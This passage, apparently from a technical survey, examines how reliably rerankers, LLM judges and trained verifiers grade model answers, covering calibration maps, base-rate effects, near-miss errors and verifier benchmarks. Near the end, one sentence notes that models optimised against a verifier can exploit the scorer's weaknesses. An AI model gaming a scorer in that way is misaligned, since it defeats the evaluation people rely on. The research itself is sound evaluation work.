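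Kev-27B and the 27-billion-parameter reranker ranked passages about equally well, but at a cut-off of 0.5, Kev-27B reached an F1 of 57.2 and the reranker only 48.3. The reranker's probabilities were too low, so it kept only about eight of the 100 passages per query. A plausible reason is that only one in 16 passages in its training data was marked as relevant.

A yes/no loss does not guarantee good calibration, since Qwen3-Reranker-8B also learned from one and had an ECE of 0.257.

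*DecisionRank* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports good calibration from ranking supervision alone, but for the probability that a model correctly picks the more relevant of two documents. A ranking loss can calibrate that probability if it is computed from the difference between the two documents' scores, because adding a constant to both scores leaves the difference unchanged. This does not show that a single document's score is calibrated, and a grader needs to know whether a response is correct, not whether it is better than another.

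### When a map carries over to new data

Zhuang and colleagues tested whether a calibration map fitted on one year's data still works on another year's. They fitted a Platt map for each model on 2,257 human-judged query-passage pairs from TREC Deep Learning 2019, then applied the maps unchanged to 2,786 pairs from 2021, which came from a new collection of passages. They asked Jev and the other language models to grade passages on the assessors' scale, with the official definitions.

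Before calibration, every model was overconfident. Of the 2021 pairs that Jev scored above 0.9, 66% were relevant. For MiniLM, a small cross-encoder, the figure was 42%. The table shows how the maps changed the results.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.211 | 0.100 | 0.213 | 0.147 | 0.861 |
| pplx-decider (27B) | 0.212 | 0.094 | 0.192 | 0.144 | 0.878 |
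| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 0.291 | 0.121 | 0.280 | 0.177 | 0.811 |
| monoT5-3B (reranker) | 0.359 | 0.177 | 0.327 | 0.193 | 0.823 |
| MiniLM | 0.503 | 0.108 | 0.476 | 0.188 | 0.766 |

MiniLM started with by far the worst ECE and ended up with one close to Jev's. Its Brier score is still much worse than Jev's because it separates relevant passages from irrelevant ones less well, and the map can't change that.

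The maps also removed most of the effect of wording. Before calibration, Jev's Brier score was 0.322 with a simpler two-level question and 0.213 with the assessors' question. After Zhuang and colleagues fitted a separate map for each question, the scores were 0.156 and 0.147. Six other wordings gave similar results. A user can therefore correct for poor wording, but has to fit a new map after changing the question.

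Jev returned probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 for 1,006 of the 2,786 pairs, and 158 of these were wrong. A probability of 0 or 1 has an infinite logit, so Zhuang and colleagues first limited all probabilities to between 0.000001 and 0.999999. The errors still greatly increased the *log loss*, the average of the yes/no loss, which is very high for confident mistakes. Each of the 158 errors has a loss of 13.8, and together they contribute about 0.78 to Jev's log loss of 1.315. A Platt map can make these scores less extreme, but it gives every pair with a score of 1 the same new probability, whether the pair is relevant or not.

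### Why the labels used for fitting matter

Dinzinger and colleagues also fitted Platt maps, with very different results. Their labels came from 1,000 queries in MS MARCO, where only about one passage per query is marked relevant. When they applied the maps to TREC data and kept every passage with a probability of at least 0.5, Qwen3-Reranker-8B's F1 fell from 46.3 to 7.4, and no reranker scored above 8.1.

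The main reason is the difference in base rates. If a query has 100 candidates and one is marked as relevant, the base rate is 1%. In the TREC data it was about 25%, judging from a small chat model that answered "yes" to almost everything and had an ECE of 0.750. If relevant and irrelevant passages otherwise get the same scores in both datasets, only the intercept of the map has to change:

b_new = b_old + log(π_new / (1 − π_new)) − log(π_old / (1 − π_old))

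If the base rate π rises from 1% to 25%, the intercept increases by 3.5. Without this correction, a passage with an 80% chance of being relevant gets a probability of only 11%, and a passage needs a true chance of about 97% to get a probability of 50%.

The unmarked relevant passages in MS MARCO add to the problem, because the map treats them as irrelevant. Assessors had judged every pair in the TREC data that Zhuang and colleagues used for fitting, and they judged the 2021 pairs on the same scale. This explains why a map with the same two parameters worked in one case and failed in the other.

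The ECE alone would not have revealed the failure, because Qwen3-Reranker-8B's ECE improved after Platt scaling, from 0.257 to 0.227. All the rerankers ended up between 0.226 and 0.238, about what a model would get by giving every passage a probability close to 0. The passages stayed in the same order, so a much lower cut-off would have restored the original selection.

Temperature scaling on the same MS MARCO labels did less harm because it has no intercept. A probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5, so the same passages pass the cut-off. It also improved calibration less, lowering Qwen3-Reranker-8B's ECE only to 0.237.

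The maps that Zhuang and colleagues fitted were less successful in new domains. On four other search collections, including news articles and research on COVID-19, monoT5's average ECE fell from 0.177 to 0.095, but Jev's rose from 0.175 to 0.206. Jev's Brier score improved on two collections and worsened on the other two. The definition of relevance was also broader, with passages at the lowest positive grade now counted as relevant, so a map fitted to the stricter TREC definition may have lowered some probabilities too much.

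A map fitted on some items may not work on others, even within one task. Tang and Zheng cite a study of Jev as a judge in which temperatures fitted on small pilot sets worked unevenly on other items from the same task.

### Applying this to answer matching

The TREC studies measure whether a passage is relevant to a query, not whether a response matches a target answer, so their numbers can't be used for a grader. Even if 66% of the passages that Jev scores above 0.9 are relevant, the share of correct responses above 0.9 could be higher, since comparing two short answers is often easier than judging a passage. It could also be lower on questions with many near misses, such as "The fighting stopped in 1919", which is relevant to the query but wrong.

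The closest task in the tests by Deußer and colleagues is PAWS, in which a model decides whether two sentences that share many words mean the same thing. Jev was right on 85.0% of the pairs and had an ECE of 0.040, compared with 0.056 for Qwen3.8-27B. This is encouraging, but PAWS has no question that determines which differences matter, and its sentences are much shorter than many chat model responses.

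The same mathematics applies, including the effect of the base rate. Suppose a user fits a map from scores to probabilities on responses from a model that is right half the time, then grades a model that is right 80% of the time. If the score distributions for correct and wrong responses stay the same, a response with a mapped probability of 0.70 has a 90% chance of being correct.

A user can also apply Platt scaling to A-VERT. The logit of its normalised score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two group scores, so the map becomes

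p′ = σ(a × log(S_correct / S_wrong) + b)

To fit a and b, the user needs human labels for a sample of responses, preferably from the same benchmark and model. The resulting p′ estimates the chance that a response is correct, so the estimated chance that a rejection is right is 1 − p′.

This map has the same limitation as the score gap. In the earlier example, the ratio is 19 for the clear correct answer and 20 for the refusal. As long as a is positive, the map therefore gives the refusal a slightly higher probability of being correct, whatever labels the user fits it on.

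## Wrong answers that score high

A verifier's AUROC depends on the wrong answers in the test as well as on the verifier. Suppose someone sorts the wrong responses into types. Let w_k be the share of wrong responses that belong to type k, and AUROC_k the verifier's AUROC when only that type is tested. Then

AUROC = Σ_k w_k × AUROC_k

For example, a verifier might have an AUROC of 0.99 against refusals and 0.70 against near misses such as "1919". Its overall AUROC is 0.96 if nine in ten wrong responses in the test are refusals and the rest are near misses, but 0.76 if only two in ten are refusals. Both figures are correct, but neither means much without knowing the mix. A-VERT's narrower gaps on multiple-choice questions, which have many near misses, fit this pattern.

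The table gives an invented example of each kind of error that tends to score high.

| Error | Target sentence | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Shared wording, different meaning | "In 1918, the fighting stopped on the Western Front." | "In 1918, the fighting on the Western Front stopped the German advance." |
| Negation | "The fighting stopped in 1918." | "The fighting did not stop in 1918." |
| Changed number, unit or date | "The fighting stopped in 1918." | "The fighting stopped in 1919." |
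| Right entity in the wrong role | "Germany asked the Allies for an armistice." | "The Allies asked Germany for an armistice." |
| Several answers | "1918" | "1918 or 1919" |

### Shared wording

Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*, tested how much rerankers rely on words shared by the query and the passage. They compared six rerankers with BM25, a keyword-matching formula, on three datasets. Natural Questions (NQ) has real search queries and Wikipedia passages, LitQA2 has questions about biomedical papers, and DRUID pairs fact-checked claims with possible evidence from the web. The table shows how often each method ranked a relevant passage first.

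| Method | NQ | LitQA2 | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 65% | 76% | 68% |
| BGE (Gemma version) | 68% | 78% | 73% |
| Jina turbo | 56% | 61% | 69% |
| Jina base | 68% | 65% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 51% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 50% | 73% |
| BM25 | 46% | 67% | 66% |

All six rerankers beat BM25 on NQ, by 10 to 39 points. On DRUID, the best rerankers were only 7 points ahead of BM25, and Jina base was a point behind it. BM25 also beat four of the six on LitQA2, although the two GPT-4o models probably did badly there because of limits on input length.

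To find out why, the researchers took the highest BM25 score among the relevant passages for each query and subtracted the highest score among the irrelevant ones. A negative result means that some irrelevant passage shares more words with the query than any relevant one does. The rerankers did well when the result was high and often failed when it was low. A-VERT makes a similar comparison between its two groups, but with a reranker's scores.

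Hagström and colleagues also scored each ranking twice, once against the human labels and once against BM25's ranking. On DRUID, all six rerankers matched BM25 more closely than they matched the human labels. GPT-4o's top-ranked passage was right 73% of the time by the human labels and 83% of the time by BM25's ranking. DRUID has few passages per claim, so some of this agreement is chance. GPT-4o's score against the human labels rose from 73% to 83% after the researchers adapted its prompt to fact-checking.

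A grader that depends on shared words in this way will accept some wrong responses and reject some correct paraphrases.

### Relevant but without the answer

A text can also match a question closely without containing the answer. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with tables in *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*. In their example, someone asks which supplier had deliveries more than two weeks overdue in the third quarter of 2023. One table lists suppliers for that quarter and contains the answer. Another covers other periods but includes a delivery that was 14 days late. An embedding model gave the first table a score of 0.88 and the second 0.89.

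The benchmark TCR-Bench has 209 questions and 637 tables. Only one table answers each question, but it belongs to a family of "sibling" tables made from the same source, which look similar but lack the answer. The best embedding model ranked a table from the right family first for 67.0% of the questions, but ranked the table with the answer first for only 18.2%. Within the right family, it was no better than chance at picking the table with the answer.

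Rerankers narrowed this gap but didn't close it. When Qwen3-Reranker-8B reordered the top ten candidates, it ranked the right table first for 57.4% of the questions. Some of the failures occurred because the first search had missed the right table. But a general language model that reordered the same candidates put the right table in its top five for 73.7% of the questions, so the table was among the candidates at least that often. The reranker therefore ranked a wrong table above the right one for at least 16% of all questions.

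Training on sibling tables helped only with similar data. A small embedding model trained this way found the right table for 49.3% of the benchmark questions but only 6.5% of questions about a company's real tables. A verifier trained on one kind of near miss may also fail on another kind.

### Negation

NevIR, a benchmark for negation, contains pairs of nearly identical passages with two queries for each pair, one answered by each passage. A model gets credit only if it ranks the passages correctly for both queries, so guessing gives 25% (*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, 2025).

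*Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on 1,363 of these pairs, mixed in with other search results. The reranker bge-reranker-v2-m3, one of the weaker models in the A-VERT experiment, chose the right passage for 69.8% of queries, but for both queries in only 43.4% of pairs. If its errors on the two queries were independent, it would have got both right in about 49% of pairs. The shortfall suggests that it sometimes ranks the same passage higher whichever query it gets.

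Qwen3-14B, a general language model, also graded each passage from 0 to 4 after reasoning about it. It got 59.0% of pairs right, with the original search scores breaking ties. Ties occurred for 27% of the queries and accounted for 61% of the remaining errors. In most ties, the model gave both passages the top grade, even though only one satisfied the query. Its accuracy on single queries fell from 77.5% to 64.8%, below the BGE reranker's 70.0%, when it graded only the two passages and had no search scores to break ties.

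Error rates in answer matching could be quite different. But if a grader gives "stopped" and "did not stop" the same top grade, its grades can't be used to reject the wrong one.

### Numbers, dates and units

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gives Alice a 20% stake and the other gives her 5%. Thirteen embedding models chose the right answer 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They scored highest on decimals such as 0.5, at 62%, and did no better than chance on four-digit whole numbers.

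Years such as 1918 and 1919 are also four-digit numbers. But the questions are about whether a number is above or below a limit, while a grader usually has to check whether two numbers are equal. Deng and colleagues also did not test rerankers, which process both texts together.

Still, that may not be enough when a date or another qualifier decides which answer is right. *Joint Constraint Aggregation for Qualifier-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented QA* (2026) reports a test in which BGE's large reranker scored passages to choose between candidate answers. On the hardest questions in three datasets, the reranker was 35 to 51 points less accurate than a method built on Llama 4 Scout, a general language model.

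Units raise a different problem because graders follow different conventions. In *AutoVerifier* (2026), a question asks for a torque in newton metres and the target is "6.79Nm". The system accepts "6.79" because the question already specifies the unit. The grading prompt in *CoSineVerifier* (2025) is more lenient and treats "16" and "16km" as equivalent. Anyone testing a verifier on unit errors first has to decide which differences count as errors. A missing unit may be harmless, but "6.79 kNm" is wrong by a factor of 1,000, even though it differs from the target by only one letter.

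### The right names in the wrong roles

In *When Direction Matters*, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested whether models' rankings reflect who did what to whom. Each test case has a query and two documents that mention the same things in opposite roles, such as "A causes B" and "B causes A". An instruction specifies which direction the user wants. The researchers then reversed the instruction, which also reversed the correct ranking. They also wrote each instruction in two ways.

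The controls were instructions that changed an obvious attribute, such as the intended audience, or swapped which feature to include and which to exclude. The figures below are the percentages of cases in which a model ranked the documents correctly under every instruction.

| Model | Attribute changed | Include and exclude swapped | Roles reversed | Roles reversed, more natural texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
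| Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B | 100% | 100% | 10.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3-Reranker-4B | 100% | 100% | 29.2% | 47% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 100% | 94% | 2.0% | 12% |
| Guessing | 25% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

This standard is strict because one mistake in four fails the case. On single rankings with reversed roles, the two rerankers were right 65.8% and 80.5% of the time. But a test with only the two control conditions would have shown no difference between them. They did about equally well in the A-VERT experiment.

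A-VERT's bAbI targets show how a grader could miss such an error. If the correct candidate is "Fred gave the apple to Mary", the wrong candidates replace Fred with other names. The response "Mary gave the apple to Fred" shares both names with the correct candidate, so the grader would probably match it to that candidate and accept it. Adding the reversed sentence to the wrong group would help only if the reranker can distinguish the giver from the receiver.

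Search training does little to teach this distinction. In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) tested MaxSim, a scoring method that finds the best match in one text for each token in the other. MaxSim improved search rankings but gave near-perfect scores to pairs that differed by a negation, a swapped role or a reversed spatial relation. A small model trained on such pairs separated them much better. Adding these pairs to the training of embedding models instead reduced search quality by 8 to 9% for three models and 40% for a fourth. They conclude that checking whether two texts mean the same thing needs its own training data and calibration.

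### Several answers at once

Answers such as "1918 or 1919" can mislead LLM judges as well as rerankers. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) changed one fact in a set of source passages and had three language models answer questions from the altered text. The same three models then checked the answers against the original passages. They flagged 84.6% of answers that gave only the false value, but only 66.7% of those that gave both the false and true values. The second rate is uncertain because only 45 answers gave both (95% interval: 54.5% to 78.8%).

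Some of these errors come from the grading rule. The judge prompt in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) accepts an answer if any part of it agrees with the target, so "1918 or 1919" could pass. The prompt in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) rejects an answer that presents several candidates unless all of them are correct. Two verifiers can therefore grade the same hedged answer differently, even if both follow their rules perfectly.

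A long explanation can also raise a wrong answer's score. In another case from *AutoVerifier*, the target is "Yes", but the response gives a long explanation and ends with "No". Much of the explanation may fit the target, so the system extracts the final "No" and compares only that with the target.

### Easy and hard wrong answers in video

The clearest evidence that the choice of wrong answers can change a conclusion comes from research on video. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (Weng and Huang, 2026) studies models that check whether a statement agrees with a video. In one task, an object is hidden under one of three cups, which are then shuffled. The verifier scores descriptions of the object's path.

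Some wrong descriptions start under the wrong cup, an error that can be seen at the beginning of the video. Others start and end under the right cups and are wrong only in the middle. The win rate, which is how often the true description scored higher than the wrong one, was 0.85 to 0.96 against descriptions with a wrong start. It was only 0.46 to 0.58 against those wrong in the middle, where guessing gives 0.50.

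These ranges cover six combinations of model and task that met criteria fixed in advance. One criterion was that the win rate drop, so the six make the effect look more general than it is. In a combination that missed this criterion, the win rate fell from 0.77 to 0.61. The drop also depends little on vision. When the researchers replaced the video with a written list of events, win rates against descriptions wrong in the middle were still only 0.53 to 0.66.

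#### Choosing a verifier on the wrong test

Weng and Huang then used 400 natural videos to measure the harm a poor test does. They paired each true statement with two false ones. For a question about some jars at the moment a cell phone first appears, one false statement is that the phone never appears. The other is right that the phone appears but wrong about whether the jars are visible.

The eight candidate verifiers were four models, each with and without written reasoning. Choosing the verifier that best rejected denials gave 54.1% accuracy on wrong details in new videos, while choosing the one that best rejected wrong details gave 63.0%. The difference is 8.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 15.3.

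The test with denials always favoured InternVL3.5-38B without reasoning. This model was 86.5% accurate against denials when given the video and 74.6% without it, so it could recognise most denials from their wording alone.

Wrong details are also much closer than denials to the mistakes that models make. The researchers had another model answer the same questions and labelled 100 of its wrong answers by hand. Of these, 73 got a detail wrong, 3 denied the event and 24 contained other errors. When the verifiers chose among five of this model's answers to each question, the verifier selected on wrong details raised accuracy from 44.0% to about 53%, while the verifier selected on denials raised it to only about 48%.

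#### When written reasoning helps

When these verifiers answer without writing out their reasoning, they give a *direct judgment*, and the code reads the probabilities of the allowed answers, as it does with Qwen3-Reranker. Weng and Huang compared direct judgments with *reasoned judgments*, in which the model writes an explanation before it answers.

The controlled tasks used pairs of videos with the same beginning and end but different events in between. Each pair came with two descriptions, each correct for only one of the videos. A verifier had to get both videos right to be counted correct, so guessing gives 25%. The last column of the table shows how reasoning changed accuracy against denials on the natural videos.

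| Model | Both videos right, direct | Both videos right, reasoned | Change against denials on natural videos (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 9.2% | 100% | −23.5 |
| GLM-4.5V | 9.2% | 90% | −6.1 (not significant) |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 5.0% | 70% | −22.9 |
| Molmo2-8B | 1.7% | 25% | −5.1 (not significant) |

Reasoning helped three of the models work out the object's position after each move. When the models judged directly, they got at most 12.5% of pairs right, even with a written list of the events. All four got every pair right when given a list of the positions after each event, so they could compare the positions but couldn't work them out without writing them down.

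On natural videos, the model first has to find the event in question. Qwen often missed it and then reasoned that it had never happened. It drew this conclusion in 396 of the 440 answers it got wrong when reasoning. Reasoning did not significantly improve any of the four models' results on wrong details.

#### What carries over to text

The size of these effects is specific to the video tasks, but the selection problem applies to any verifier. A grader that recognises refusals but can't tell 1918 from 1919 could score well on a benchmark full of refusals. For LLM judges, the equivalent of the control without video is to hide the target answer. If a judge's accuracy hardly falls, either the wrong responses are easy to spot without the target answer or the judge can already answer the questions itself.

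Descriptions that are wrong only in the middle are like answers with several parts in which only a middle part is wrong. If the target is "1914, 1916, 1918", the response "1914, 1917, 1918" has the right beginning and end. This result provides little evidence about short answers, such as a single year, because they have no middle.

Written reasoning will probably help when the comparison takes several steps, as when a response says "four years after the war began in 1914" and the target is "1918". It could make judgments worse when the judge must find the final answer in a long response, because a judge that misses the answer may write that there isn't one. Weng and Huang did not test text responses, so users should compare judgments with and without written reasoning on their own data.

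### Testing each type of error

The most useful wrong answers for testing a checker are the ones the answering model itself gives. A user can collect its responses to a sample of questions, label them by hand and sort the wrong ones by type. Benchmarks for trained verifiers also supply labelled responses, but the models that wrote those responses may make different mistakes from the answering model.

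If a type of error is too rare to measure, the user can create more examples by changing correct responses. Following earlier work, *NumColBERT* (2026) replaces a number with another value that occurs in the data for the same quantity and unit, which keeps the error plausible. Negations and swapped names are also easy to add. Some changes leave the response correct or make it absurd, so someone has to check the results. Selvam and Ghosh required each altered fact to pass five checks, and 25 of their 300 examples failed.

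The user should then report separation for each type, with the number of examples. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) gives results in this form for an LLM that grades answers about meetings. The researchers planted one error in each of 239 correct answers and counted how many the grader detected.

| Planted error | Detected | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong time or date | 12 of 12 | 100% |
| Swapped speakers | 93 of 95 | 97.9% |
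| Reversed claim | 55 of 58 | 94.8% |
| Invented fact | 15 of 18 | 83.3% |
| Changed number | 44 of 56 | 78.6% |
| All | 219 of 239 | 91.6% |

The overall detection rate depends on the mix of error types. If half of the errors were changed numbers and the rest kept their current proportions, the grader would detect 87.1% of them. Small counts also make the rates uncertain. Detecting 12 errors out of 12 is compatible with a true rate of about 78%, which is no better than the rate for changed numbers.

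All 20 missed answers received a score of 4, just above the cut-off of 3 for reporting an error. The grader had therefore detected a problem in each of them. A stricter cut-off would have caught them all, but it would also have rejected any correct answers that scored 4. Measuring this trade-off requires a test that also includes correct answers, some of them paraphrases that share few words with the target.

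The user can calculate an overall AUROC by weighting the AUROC for each error type by that type's share of the answering model's real errors, using the formula at the start of this section. The weights need updating when the answering model changes. Answers optimised against a verifier can score high without being right because training can push a model to exploit the scorer's weaknesses, as *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) points out for reward models.

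## Models trained to check answers

Developers can train a verifier specifically to grade answers, rather than reuse a reranker as A-VERT does. Each training example contains a question, a response and a target, with a label for whether the response matches the target.

### Training on triples

For the armistice question, one training example might combine the target "1918" with the response "The guns fell silent in November 1918" and the label 1. Another might have the same target, the response "It stopped in 1919" and the label 0. The verifier takes the question, target and response together and returns a probability that the response matches the target. Training lowers the yes/no loss between that probability and the label.

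Both responses could count as relevant to the question, but these labels train the model to distinguish the two years. Most of the wrong responses are real mistakes by language models, so the data includes near misses without a separate search for hard negatives. The loss also ties each score to a probability, so the verifier can grade a response in one run with a threshold of 0.5, while A-VERT needs a list of wrong answers and a comparison with every candidate.

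Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured how much such training improves accuracy. Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters averaged about 55% accuracy when grading responses to six multiple-choice tests, and 93% after training on labelled triples. Training on a related task helps much less. JudgeLM, a family of models trained to rate answers from 1 to 10, averaged only 67% on the same tests, even with 33 billion parameters.

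### Choosing the input and the output

A verifier can take either the whole response or only the final answer that a program extracted from it. Extracted answers are short and take little compute to process, but the verifier can't correct an extraction error. A verifier given the whole response has to find the final answer itself, sometimes after thousands of words of working and abandoned attempts. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as choosing the final answer from the candidates in a response and then testing whether it is equivalent to the target. Its verifiers learn to do both at once.

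An encoder such as BERT-as-a-Judge has a classification head that returns a class probability. A generative verifier writes a word such as "Correct", sometimes after an explanation. The word alone can't be calibrated or compared with a threshold, so a user who wants a score has to get the model's probabilities for the possible verdicts. Generating explanations takes extra computation, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that it did not make general language models more accurate judges on the tasks they tested.

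### BERT-as-a-Judge

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues built BERT-as-a-Judge (April 2026) by training EuroBERT, an encoder with 210 million parameters, on about a million triples from seven of the 15 tasks in their regex study. Nemotron-Super-v1.5, a much larger language model, supplied the labels. Training took about 20 GPU hours, and BERT-as-a-Judge grades a response in about 0.2 seconds on a laptop processor.

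The encoder's accuracy was 97.7% on multiple choice, 89.2% on context extraction (finding an answer in a passage) and 93.9% on mathematics, compared with 88.8%, 73.0% and 87.3% for the regex method. The next table compares the encoder with two general models that judged without writing an explanation. It averages the published accuracies separately for tasks that were and were not in the encoder's training data.

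| Tasks | BERT-as-a-Judge (0.21B) | Gemma-3 12B | Qwen-3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, in training | 99.2% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Multiple choice, new | 96.2% | 95.7% | 97.1% |
| Context extraction, in training | 90.1% | 85.4% | 83.7% |
| Context extraction, new | 88.2% | 91.3% | 85.2% |
| Mathematics, in training | 96.3% | 96.4% | 96.3% |
| Mathematics, new | 92.5% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

The encoder performs about as well as models more than 50 times its size. Its clearest lead is on context extraction, but only on the tasks it trained on. Gemma is 3 points ahead on the two that were new to the encoder. Part of the encoder's lead may therefore come from learning how Nemotron labels the training datasets.

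The encoder also works on responses from models that were not in its training data. When the developers left a model family out of training, accuracy on that family's responses usually fell by less than two points. The format of the responses mattered more. An encoder trained on responses that end with "Final answer:" was 84.3% accurate on free-form responses to context extraction questions, compared with 91.6% for one trained on free-form responses. The developers recommend the free-form version.

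Using the encoder only when the regex extracts nothing saves computation but loses most of the benefit. This combination reached only 75.2% on context extraction, because the regex usually extracts something and the comparison then fails.

#### Leaving out the question

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also trained an encoder on only the response and the target, without the question. Accuracy hardly changed on multiple choice (97.3%) or mathematics (93.9%), but on context extraction it fell from 89.2% to 84.2%. Answers taken from a passage often include more or less detail than the target, and the question determines whether the difference matters, as with "1918" and "November 1918".

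A-VERT also leaves out the question. Its experiment used mostly multiple-choice questions, where the encoder lost almost nothing from this omission, so its results may understate how much this hurts performance on other benchmarks.

#### Thresholds and calibration

The encoder's accuracy stayed nearly the same over a wide range of thresholds on all three task types. The developers conclude that the scores separate matching responses from the rest well enough to use a threshold of 0.5 everywhere.

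A benchmark score can change with the threshold even when the verifier's accuracy doesn't. Suppose 2% of responses score between 0.5 and 0.9, and half of these are correct. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 corrects as many verdicts as it makes wrong, so the verifier's accuracy stays the same, but the tested model's score drops by 2 points. Stable accuracy also means that a different threshold would not remove the remaining errors, which affect about one verdict in ten on context extraction.

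The raw probabilities were fairly well calibrated. Temperature scaling (T = 1.75) moved them almost exactly onto the diagonal of a reliability diagram. However, the diagram combines all the tasks in one curve, which can hide calibration errors on individual tasks.

### Calibrated to another model's labels

Nemotron produced both the training labels and the labels in that diagram. A calibrated score of 0.9 therefore means that Nemotron would accept about 90% of responses with that score. The share that a person would accept depends on how often Nemotron's labels match human labels.

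Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues use the agreement rate from their human check, ρ = 0.975, to convert accuracy against Nemotron's labels, A_S, into an estimate of accuracy against human labels, A_H:

A_H = (2ρ − 1) × A_S + 1 − ρ

The encoder matches human judgment when it agrees with a correct label or disagrees with an incorrect one. Its calculated accuracy by that standard is 87.2% for context extraction (0.95 × 0.892 + 0.025) and 95.3% for multiple choice.

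The formula assumes that the encoder agrees with Nemotron equally often on good and bad labels. On multiple choice, where they agree 97.7% of the time, it therefore assumes that the encoder repeats 97.7% of the bad labels. The true share could be higher, since the encoder learned from Nemotron and could have picked up its mistakes. But even if the encoder repeated all of the bad labels, its accuracy would be 95.2%, only 0.1 points below the formula's estimate.

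Individual scores are a bigger concern than average accuracy. If label errors were equally common among all responses, the same conversion would apply to probabilities, and a calibrated 0.99 would mean a 96.6% chance that a person would accept the response. But the errors are not spread evenly. Of the 80 labels that annotators disputed, 33% concerned ambiguous answers and 22% concerned long responses with several intermediate answers. (In another 19%, the human annotator had misread something.)

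Suppose Nemotron wrongly accepts a fifth of the long responses that mention the target but give a different final answer. An encoder that learns to make the same mistake will score these responses highly, and a reliability diagram based on Nemotron's labels won't reveal the error. To find it, someone would have to compare the scores with human labels for long responses alone.

Label errors also limit comparisons between verifiers. On the multiple-choice tasks, people disagreed with 2.5% to 3.7% of the labels, so a difference of half a point between two judges could reflect which one judges answers more like Nemotron does.

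### xVerify and CompassVerifier

For xVerify (April 2025), Chen and colleagues relied more heavily on human labels. They collected 191,600 responses from 19 language models to questions from 24 datasets, covering multiple choice, mathematics, short answers and classification. GPT-4o labelled each selected response twice, with different prompts. People then checked every label in the two test sets, but in the training set they checked only the harder mathematics problems and the cases where the two labels differed. They would therefore have missed any easier training example that GPT-4o mislabelled the same way both times.

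The developers then added variety by renumbering options, adding irrelevant ones, rewriting mathematical answers in equivalent forms and rephrasing the sentence that states the answer. The final training set had 43,204 examples. They used it to train 14 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

All the verifiers were more than 95% accurate on both test sets. One test set resembled the training data. The other, the generalization set, had questions from seven new datasets and included responses from four new models. On that set, the smallest verifier reached 95.5% accuracy and a 14-billion-parameter one reached 96.7%, compared with 96.2% for GPT-4o.

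Liu, Liu and colleagues argued in *CompassVerifier* (2025) that such tests are too easy to show differences between verifiers. In August 2025 they released a benchmark, VerifierBench, and verifiers with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They began with more than 1.3 million responses and filtered them in stages.

1. Three Qwen2.5 models graded each response, and the developers discarded those on which all three agreed.
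2. DeepSeek-V3 graded the rest with several prompts. Responses that got the same verdict every time went into the training data.
3. People labelled about 5,000 of the responses still in dispute. After further filtering, 2,817 of these became the test set.

VerifierBench has a third label, "invalid", for responses that are cut off, repetitive or refusals, and for faulty questions and targets. These make up 7% of the test set. The results below count them as incorrect so that verifiers with only two labels can be included.

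To train CompassVerifier, Liu and colleagues added equivalent versions of formulas to the training data, along with examples based on mistakes that human experts had found in model-generated labels. Together, these additions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on VerifierBench from 84.0% to 87.5%. The largest model reached 90.8%, with an F1 of 87.7%.

### Why xVerify does worse on VerifierBench

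On VerifierBench, the 8-billion-parameter xVerify was only 80.8% accurate, with an F1 of 70.4%.

Much of the drop reflects the difficulty of the test. GPT-4o fell by about 20 points, from 96.2% on xVerify's generalization set to 76.4% on VerifierBench, and the smallest xVerify model fell by about 16, from 95.5% to 79.8%. GPT-4o may have had some advantage on xVerify's data because it helped label that data, although people checked the labels. VerifierBench leaves out every response on which the three Qwen2.5 models agreed, so accuracy on it does not estimate accuracy on ordinary responses.

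A training experiment suggests that these hard cases matter less in ordinary use. Liu and colleagues trained a small model by reinforcement learning, using different verifiers to determine which answers earned a reward. The model solved 21.2% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition after training with CompassVerifier-7B and 19.8% after training with Qwen3-14B, although the two verifiers' scores on VerifierBench are 14 points apart. Training with Math-Verify, which uses fixed rules, led to only 8.9%.

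The mix of answer types also matters, as the results by type show.

| Answer type | Share of VerifierBench | xVerify-8B accuracy | xVerify-8B F1 | CompassVerifier-32B accuracy | CompassVerifier-32B F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 31.6% | 92.6% | 94.0% | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Sequence | 16.6% | 88.3% | 35.3% | 93.2% | 74.6% |
| Number | 15.4% | 65.2% | 36.3% | 80.9% | 74.7% |
| Short text | 12.6% | 65.3% | 28.1% | 88.4% | 79.8% |
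| Formula | 12.2% | 66.6% | 24.8% | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Several sub-questions | 10.0% | 73.0% | 51.3% | 93.6% | 89.2% |
| Yes or no | 1.6% | 71.7% | 71.1% | 95.7% | 95.8% |

xVerify still does well on multiple choice. Sequences and answers with several parts were not separate categories in its training data, and F1 is low on both. But the mix can't explain everything, because accuracy also fell within a single type. The xVerify models listed in the main results were about 97% accurate on short answers in their own tests, compared with 65.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model here.

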